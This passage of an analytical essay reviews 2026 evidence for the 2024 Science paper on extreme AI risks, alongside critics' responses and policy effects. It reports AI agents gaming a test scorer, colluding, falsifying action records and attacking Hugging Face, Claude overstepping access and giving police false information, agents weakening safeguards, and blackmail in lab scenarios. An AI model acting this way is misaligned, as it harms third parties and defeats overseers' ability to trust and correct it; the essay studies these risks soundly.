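Criminals can misuse an AI system even if it has no harmful tendencies of its own, because a person supplies the goal. Bengio and colleagues report that companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. Fraud with AI-generated content is also well documented, though there is little systematic data on how common it is. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. This supports the 2024 paper's warning that tests cannot reliably show that a model lacks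 a dangerous ability, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used such an ability.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence on unintended goals comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two worked for METR, and the third was chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information.

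OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of whether they could exploit weaknesses in software. The instructions allowed them to exploit only one intended weakness in each target, and the test's designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the targets could not be exploited that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could pass without doing the tasks as instructed.

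This closely matches the paper's description of systems that pursue "the literal specification rather than the intended outcome". The agents pursued the score rather than the skill OpenAI wanted to measure. The paper also suggested that AI systems might form coalitions with each other, which was purely speculative in 2024. At Hugging Face, one agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which an account based only on self-preservation would not predict.

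The agents' written reasoning shows they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. At least 20% of the agents in the sample expressed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained falsified entries, all of them small trials as far as the investigators could tell. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people.

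A passing score is a narrow goal that an agent can reach without controlling society. The break-in therefore doesn't refute the earlier objection in the newsletter The Violet Hour that a system would threaten civilization only if it had much broader goals. It also doesn't show which of the paper's two routes to unintended goals, if either, was responsible. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the company redacted some details of the model's training. One researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. The investigators' agreed questions did not cover how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

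### Incidents at Anthropic

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) were less dramatic. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data and got around limits on its web access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), a Claude model told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing someone "matching the description". Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but they are still evidence for the paper's claim because nobody had asked Claude to give police false information.

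Anthropic considered an earlier set of incidents significantly more severe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

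Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the British institute's tests of the model Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 11 to 35%. The rate applies only to similar tests, because AISI had given the model a hacking task and deliberate internet access, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were switched off. Neither this rate nor the four cases in 481 million records shows how often an AI system would misbehave in ordinary work.

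Claude had received false information in the September cases, but its mistaken belief does not fully explain its attacks. When Anthropic edited one of the records to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. However, Anthropic also found that Claude did not stray from its assigned exercises, coordinate with other agents or try to hide evidence, and that it sometimes tried to stop.

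"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress," published in *Science* in 2024, stated that researchers had so far seen AI exploit weaknesses in safety measures only in theory or in the laboratory. That is no longer true. EconoTimes reports that, according to OpenAI, two coding agents in use at the company weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

### Experiments on misaligned behavior

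Experiments can isolate a cause, which real-world incidents seldom do. One of the best known, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, by Betley and colleagues, was published in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. None of the examples mentioned ethics or AI's relationship with people. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. In other versions of the experiment, the rate was as high as 50%. Betley and colleagues called the effect "emergent misalignment".

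A comparison model trained on secure code did not develop the problem. Neither did one trained on the same insecure code with requests that gave an innocent reason for it, such as a computer security class. So the insecure code alone did not cause the problem, and the implied intention behind it seems to have made the difference.

*Nature*'s referees could examine this experiment's methods and results. The experiment is strong evidence that training can produce tendencies nobody intended. It is weaker evidence about dangerous autonomous systems, because the researchers chose harmful training data and mostly measured the model's written answers to questions, and a model can write that humans should be enslaved without having made a plan to do it.

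Other laboratory studies gave models more freedom to act. Anthropic placed leading models in invented workplace scenarios and found that they sometimes took actions involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Its later case studies include agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript.

Summerfield and colleagues (2025), many of them at AISI, objected to how researchers interpret such work. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers believed chimpanzees were forming sentences in sign language, but the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and concluded that he was largely imitating his teachers and responding to their cues. Summerfield and colleagues argue that work on scheming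 repeats the ape researchers' mistakes because it relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks clear hypotheses and control conditions, and describes behavior in terms of human motives without a theory to justify them.

The objection is strongest against invented scenarios that leave a model few choices, because the model may be continuing a familiar story about a rogue machine. It is weaker against emergent misalignment, where comparison models served as controls. Anthropic argues that case studies are useful because a concrete example lets developers look for similar failures and measure them. That is a good reason to collect examples, but developers still need those measurements to know how common the behavior is.

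The 2026 incidents also make part of the dispute less important. Hugging Face's servers were compromised whether or not the word "scheming" fits the agents, and AISI itself reported the Mythos 5 case. But motives still matter for predicting what agents will do. If an agent cheats only when its task is impossible, the remedy is a better test, but an agent that seeks influence in many situations would be dangerous even if the test were perfect. One developer has reported substantial progress in reducing such behavior in the original blackmail tests, though this doesn't show that the same methods would work on more capable systems.

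### Handing over the checking

In the paper's other route to loss of control, people come to rely on AI because human checking is slow and expensive. AI use has grown, and Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading systems every week. That figure doesn't measure how much checking people have given up, but the investigations of the 2026 incidents offer two good examples.

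Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, to analyze it. They spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI supplied. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators missed for some time. The investigators had to rely substantially on the agents' work and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. They still thought the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Anthropic likewise had Claude review 9.2 million records of its models' behavior to search for further incidents.

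In both cases, people delegated because of the volume of material, not because of the competition that the *Science* paper emphasized. They could still question the results or stop using the tools. The examples support the claim that human checking becomes impractical as AI does more, but not the claim that people will be unable to take back control.

### What remains untested

The last step of the argument is that such failures will grow into an irreversible loss of control. No incident has tested this, because people kept or regained control in every known case. They were sometimes slow to notice the failure, as when Anthropic found one of its four cases, from January 2026, only in August. But slow detection is different from being unable to stop a system that is trying to resist and is capable of it.

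The most relevant outside judgment is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which concerns Anthropic's models as of July 2026. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, which they attributed mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

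If the risk had been low because of safeguards, better safeguards might keep later models safe too. But protection that comes from limited capabilities will weaken as capabilities improve, unless something else replaces it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities could change suddenly with scale, and it allows that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Either would make good behavior in today's tests a poor guide to later systems, a warning already made in the *Science* paper.

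None of this gives a probability for the last step, and nobody knows how much more likely the incidents of 2026 were in a world where people eventually lose control than in one where they don't. If they were twice as likely, a sceptic who gave the last step a 1% chance should raise the estimate to about 2%. If they were equally likely, because developers always find faults and fix them, the estimate should stay at 1%.

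The table sorts the paper's main claims by the evidence available in December 2026.

| Claim | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI can exceed human ability | Observed | New results on long-standing open problems, though performance elsewhere is uneven |
| AI can persuade people better than human experts can | Observed | Experiments with debate champions and canvassers |
| Criminals use AI for fraud and cyberattacks | Observed | Documented cases, but little data on their frequency |
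| Training can produce tendencies that nobody intended | Observed | The *Nature* experiment |
| AI speeds up AI research | Partly observed | Agents complete many research tasks, but the overall speed-up is unknown |
| AI systems cooperate with each other and conceal their actions to reach unintended goals | Partly observed | The Hugging Face break-in, where the apparent goal was a test score |
| People hand over checking that they cannot easily take back | Partly observed | AI now reviews AI behavior, but people can still stop using it |
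| AI systems seek lasting power over people | Still inferred | Theory, and behavior in tests and incidents with narrower goals |
| These failures lead to an irreversible loss of control or extinction | Still inferred | No observed case and no reliable probability |

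## Whether critics changed their assessments

By late 2026, evidence supported several of the 2024 paper's claims, so people who had called them speculative had reason to revise part of that judgment. To show that the paper itself persuaded a critic, one would need differing statements from before and after it appeared, and evidence that the paper or its peer review contributed to the change. Some well-known critics have changed their views, at least in emphasis, but they gave other reasons.

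| Critic | In 2023 | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Fear of AI rests on the "myth" of a sudden leap to superintelligence | October 2026: an AI takeover is science fiction | None on the danger |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Loss of control is a "speculative harm" | November 2026: AI that automates AI research deserves serious study | Partial |
| Andrew Ng | Spring: worries about human-level AI are "speculative" | October 2023: fear of extinction is a lobbyists' weapon | More critical, but before the *Science* version |
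| Gary Marcus | Doubts language models, but signs the pause letter | September 2026: AI will not kill everyone by 2030 | None clear |
| Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and co-authors | The real dangers are exploitation and concentrated power | January 2026 (Bender): "AI" is not a coherent set of technologies | None for Bender |
| Melanie Mitchell | Argues against existential risk in a public debate | 2026: the Hugging Face break-in came from missing safeguards | None clear |
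| *Nature* | An editorial asks people to stop talking about an AI doomsday | January 2026: publishes an experiment on misaligned AI behavior | Unclear, since research papers do not give the editors' opinion |

Public statements are an imperfect measure of what critics think. Critics may defend a position because they have already taken it publicly, and those who have become less sure may never write about it. A better test would be to ask critics for their estimates before and after reading the paper, and to do the same with a second group whose copy omits the journal's name. Comparing how much the two groups changed their estimates would show how much the journal's name affected them.

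### Replies to the authors in October 2023

LeCun came close to replying directly in the week after the preprint appeared on 24 October 2023, but he addressed the authors' influence rather than their argument. On 29 October he told Max Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research. Two days later he told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business. DailyAI printed both posts in an article that also mentioned the preprint.

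LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for their own benefit, but he did not accuse Hinton and Bengio of this. In remarks reported in Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023), he said the real catastrophe would be a small number of companies controlling AI. That is also a forecast, though control by a few companies has more precedents than human extinction.

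LeCun did disagree with the paper about policy. On 1 November he wrote that governments could regulate AI products but should not regulate research and development, especially by limiting computing power. The *Science* version of the paper later asked governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and, if necessary, halt it. More evidence of danger might have changed LeCun's view of that request, but the objection he stated was about who would benefit from it.

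According to Business Insider, Bengio replied to LeCun that LeCun himself thought human-level AI could plausibly arrive within a few years to a few decades. Bengio accepted the same range and concluded that there was "too much uncertainty, and the stakes are too high". Both men therefore accepted a premise that many sceptics reject. They disagreed more narrowly, over how to respond to that uncertainty, and citing more papers could not settle this.

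Ng's case is less clear. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he contrasted "speculative worries about AGI" with real and possible harms from AI. After the extinction statement in May, he said he would keep an open mind and ask its signatories for their reasoning. The preprint set out that reasoning in October. Within about a week, DailyAI reported his remark to the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competing with open-source developers. Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat.

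Ng may not have read the preprint when he gave the interview, and his remark was about the companies' motives, so it doesn't show that he considered the argument and rejected it. He also made it seven months before the *Science* version appeared, so it isn't evidence of what he thought of peer review.

### LeCun after the incidents of 2026

LeCun has not publicly changed his assessment. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the recent incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, were "totally preventable". He blamed leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test AI agents, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

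That last remark is hard to reconcile with the investigation of the break-in, which found that agents had recognized the attack as outside their task. But it is true in one sense, since the agents were pursuing the score that OpenAI had set for them. That is the flawed-reward problem described in the *Science* paper. LeCun and the researchers who wrote the paper could therefore agree on much of what happened and still disagree about whether engineers will always be able to prevent it.

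Less than two weeks later, LeCun repeated his main arguments at an event in Seoul. According to 박 (2026), in the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said that AI improves gradually and in separate fields, so a system with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. He had made nearly the same point in April 2023, when he wrote that belief in a "hard take-off" was the only reason people were so worried. In his Seoul remarks, he did not answer the *Science* paper's argument that people could also lose control gradually.

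LeCun made one concession in Seoul. He said that AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. The software exception matters to this dispute because the concerns in the consensus papers include AI that writes code, finds security flaws and helps to develop its successors. LeCun still thought that AI was not intelligent enough to control people, and that proper safety standards could make developing it safer than building a jet aircraft.

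His view of the people giving the warnings has changed more than his view of the danger. In 2023 he treated the company heads' warnings as a lobbying strategy. In 2026 he told Forlini that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was "completely deluded", and that telling the public AI could kill everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Calling Amodei deluded, unlike the earlier charge of lobbying, implies that he is sincere. He also said that many people in AI safety are pushing an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement concerned with doing the most good.

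LeCun has his own interests too. He has left Meta and founded AMI Labs, and in Seoul he argued that robots need an entirely new kind of AI that can predict what will happen next. Because he is building an alternative to large language models, he has a reason to call them limited. He attributes the same kind of interest to others, though having it doesn't make him wrong.

### Narayanan and Kapoor

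Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their assessment more than any other critics in the table. In March 2023 they wrote in AI Snake Oil that pausing AI development would sidetrack serious debates "in favor of fever dreams about AGI". They recognized a need to think about AI's long-term effects, but most of the post was about why other problems mattered more.

Their tone had changed by July 2024, two months after the *Science* paper came out. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they wrote that existential risks are "necessarily somewhat speculative", because it may be too late to act by the time there is concrete evidence. In 2023 they had used "speculative" to set such risks aside, but now they used it to describe a problem that governments had to deal with. They still thought nobody could reliably estimate the probability of these risks.

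Narayanan and Kapoor then gave their own account of AI's future in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they also consider "normal" despite their enormous effects, and opposed the idea that AI is like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. That September they renamed their newsletter after the essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that the essay had become the most influential thing either of them had done, which they took as a signal to write more about the medium-term future and less about present harms. Two years earlier they had complained that worries about the future drew attention away from the present.

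In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which the two sides listed points they agreed on. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI transforms the world very quickly. Both sides agreed that nobody had solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave according to people's values, and that AI systems would continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss. They wanted people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and never to give one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it was.

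This covers much of the *Science* paper's argument, including the claims that training can go wrong and that tests may not reveal it. Narayanan and Kapoor also agreed that "strong AGI" would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. Both sides used the term for systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect such systems soon, because they thought building them would require long experience in the real world. They also thought other ways of controlling AI would help even if alignment failed.

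Their policy agreements also resemble the paper's demands. Both sides wanted independent audits during training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, detailed explanations from developers of why their systems are safe, and more technical expertise in government. Both opposed giving existing AI systems autonomous control over critical systems. Their agreements do not include the paper's demands for licensing or for a third of research budgets.

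According to the text, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft after talking to both sides. The discussion had begun in July 2025 at a two-day workshop at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, where the participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Meeting their opponents thus helped Narayanan and Kapoor find common ground, but it may not have changed their beliefs. They may already have thought in 2023 that alignment was unsolved but had little reason to say so.

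A year later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) went a little further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a nonprofit research organization called STABL. One of its main subjects is recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. They write that they take this seriously "precisely because" their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of it, and they want early warning if they are wrong. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the slower adaptation of people and organizations will limit how fast society changes.

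The first tests by Kapoor and colleagues support their own side. They asked AI agents to carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models, so they have effectively named a result that would count against them. A footnote to the 2025 list of agreements quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier admission that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if recursive self-improvement happened. LeCun's public remarks include nothing comparable.

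Most of their change had happened by November 2025, so it can't be explained by the Hugging Face break-in or Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, both in 2026. Better models could have contributed, since by then both sides thought AI might match experts on nearly all existing tests by 2027 or 2028. There is little sign that the *Science* paper contributed, though it could have. When Narayanan, Bommasani and others argued in 2025 for basing AI policy on evidence, they praised Bengio's international report and did not cite the paper. Narayanan and Kapoor later helped with the report's second edition. The report was longer and had room for sceptics, so it probably did more to involve them than the four-page paper, which people on one side had written.

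Not every critic welcomed the change. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators, Watters (2026) noted how different it is, at least rhetorically, to call AI "normal" after a bestseller called *AI Snake Oil*. Watters rejects the new label, as the talk's title suggests.

### Critics with other objections

Gary Marcus, a self-described sceptic who signed the pause letter, never fully belonged to either side. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, still has doubts. He does not think that machines are trying to take over the world or will be any time soon, though he presumes that they will eventually become superintelligent. His main objection is that even a hostile superintelligence would need some way to kill every human being, and he has never seen anyone who predicts extinction explain how it would do so "with nuance and sophistication".

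Another of Marcus's posts that week could be mistaken for a change of view. In it, he called a warning from a former Anthropic researcher "disconcerting (and plausible)". Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes the sentence and presents it as meaning that the danger of extinction is "not implausible". But Marcus was referring to the researcher's firsthand account of how people think inside two AI companies. In the same passage, he wrote that the researcher was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon.

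Bender rejects the category of AI itself. According to Wertheim's *AI as Symptom and Dream*, she, Gebru and their co-authors answered the 2023 pause letter by pointing to "worker exploitation" and "concentration of power". Popular Science reported that Gebru's research institute, DAIR, reused that response when the extinction statement came out that May. In *Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026), Bender argued that the term has been a marketing device since 1956, when John McCarthy and colleagues used it in a grant proposal to tie together unrelated projects. She writes that the term also borrows from science fiction, so audiences picture thinking machines.

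Bender's examples of unrelated technologies include programs that play chess and predict the shapes of proteins. The *Science* paper uses the same two achievements as evidence that AI can exceed human ability. She thinks grouping them creates the false impression of a single technology that is getting better at everything. This was a fair criticism of the paper's examples in 2024, but it is weaker now that a single general-purpose model can do advanced mathematics, write software and converse. Still, someone who doesn't accept that "AI" refers to one kind of thing will not accept a forecast about what AI will do, however many references it has.

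Melanie Mitchell and LeCun argued against Bengio and Tegmark in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023. Mitchell explained the Hugging Face break-in as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards, which resembles LeCun's explanation. Her account covers one incident, so it doesn't show what she now thinks about more capable systems.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

In September 2026, one person's warning reached far more people than any consensus paper. Jacob Coxon, who had worked for about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote on X when he resigned that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. The post had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

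Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. He gave his estimate of more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, also went further than before. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

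Christiano clearly changed his assessment in 2026, but he had worked on the problem for a decade and was not a sceptic. After an incident, people who already took the danger seriously may become more worried, while sceptics attribute it to bad security. Average concern can therefore rise even if no critic changes their mind.

In his warning, Coxon mainly reported what his colleagues believed. Hubinger's reply was good evidence that Coxon had described at least some of them accurately, but neither post contained new evidence that AI was dangerous. The resignation weakened the charge of self-interest, because someone who leaves a leading AI company to criticize it is unlikely to be promoting it, as Hinton had argued about his own departure in 2023. Marcus accepted that people at the companies meant what they said, and LeCun called them paranoid rather than cynical. But not everyone dropped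 the accusation. The day after Hubinger's post, Talking Points Memo reported that left-leaning critics were mostly dismissing the warning as another attempt to scare people.

Critics largely continued to call AI risk claims speculative. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) sees good reasons to investigate catastrophic risks but no basis for telling the public that extinction within four years is established science. The essay argues that evidence of a dangerous capability is not evidence that someone will deploy it, that it will defeat every safeguard, and that it will do all this by a given date. It draws on AI Impacts' survey of researchers, published in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025, and on Bengio's international report. Both document disagreement as well as serious concern, so Davila Montenegro could cite them against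 a claim that went beyond their findings.

Other observers doubted that the episode would have a lasting effect. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, says the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation triggered the alarm, and counts at least one such wave a year since the pause letter. The Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) gives another reason for the debate: several executives had endorsed slowing AI development for safety. Because so many causes arose in the same few months, nobody can say how much each contributed.

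After three years of papers and reports, the argument also continued in newsletters and on social media, much as it had in 2023. In October 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker published an open letter giving reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander replied with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), in which he calls Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable".

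### Citations and the value of a journal's name

Researchers have noticed the *Science* paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The Hebrew University's catalog lists 232 citations for it in the academic database Scopus. *Science* Policy Forums from 2011 to 2015 with similarly specific advice averaged a little over 100, although AI is a larger and faster-moving field than most of the fields they covered.

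Critics can cite a paper without endorsing it. Hoes and Gilardi, for example, cite this one for a view they call "largely speculative". Publication benefits critics by giving them a respectable, definite statement of the position to argue with. But a citation count that includes Hoes and Gilardi's article can't measure how many readers the paper persuaded.

In two experiments described earlier, reviewers judged a finance manuscript far more favorably when it carried a Nobel laureate's name, and members of the public thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe after reading five alarming headlines. Neither experiment tested a peer-review label or a report of expert agreement, and their results are hard to apply to the critics in the table. Labels and names most influence readers who can't judge a claim for themselves. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, so their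 eminence gives him little reason to defer to them. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that they didn't trust expert judgment on this question. The paper's status was more likely to impress politicians, journalists and scientists in other fields.

### Governments as a separate audience

Several of the paper's recommendations have since become promises or law, but it is unclear whether the paper contributed to this. Governments can also adopt a paper's recommendations without settling whether its forecasts are right.

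The promises sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit closely resemble the paper's if-then commitments, but some of those companies already had such policies. The summit also opened a day after the paper appeared in *Science*, so officials could hardly have negotiated the promises in response to that version. The preprint, which had been public for seven months, is a more plausible influence.

The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March 2024, before the paper came out. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Lawmakers had therefore reached similar ideas without the paper. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The paper's recommendations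 included these measures, but so did those in the expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, and SB 53 draws more directly on that report.

Neither law requires a developer to get a license before training a powerful model, or to spend a third of its research budget on safety. Lawmakers have so far mostly adopted the demands that the paper shared with its more moderate critics. Resemblance alone is weak evidence that a provision came from the paper, because so many people were proposing the same measures. Tracing a provision to the paper would require a citation in the legislative documents or a statement from someone who drafted the text.

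Parts of the US government remained unconvinced in 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the Pentagon rejected the extinction warning that AI researchers had backed. Forlini reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the Hugging Face break-in the "responsibility of OpenAI management". This is close to LeCun's view. According to Sinha, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. The *Science* paper argues that AI could surpass human abilities and that this calls for caution, but Trump took that possibility as a reason to go faster.
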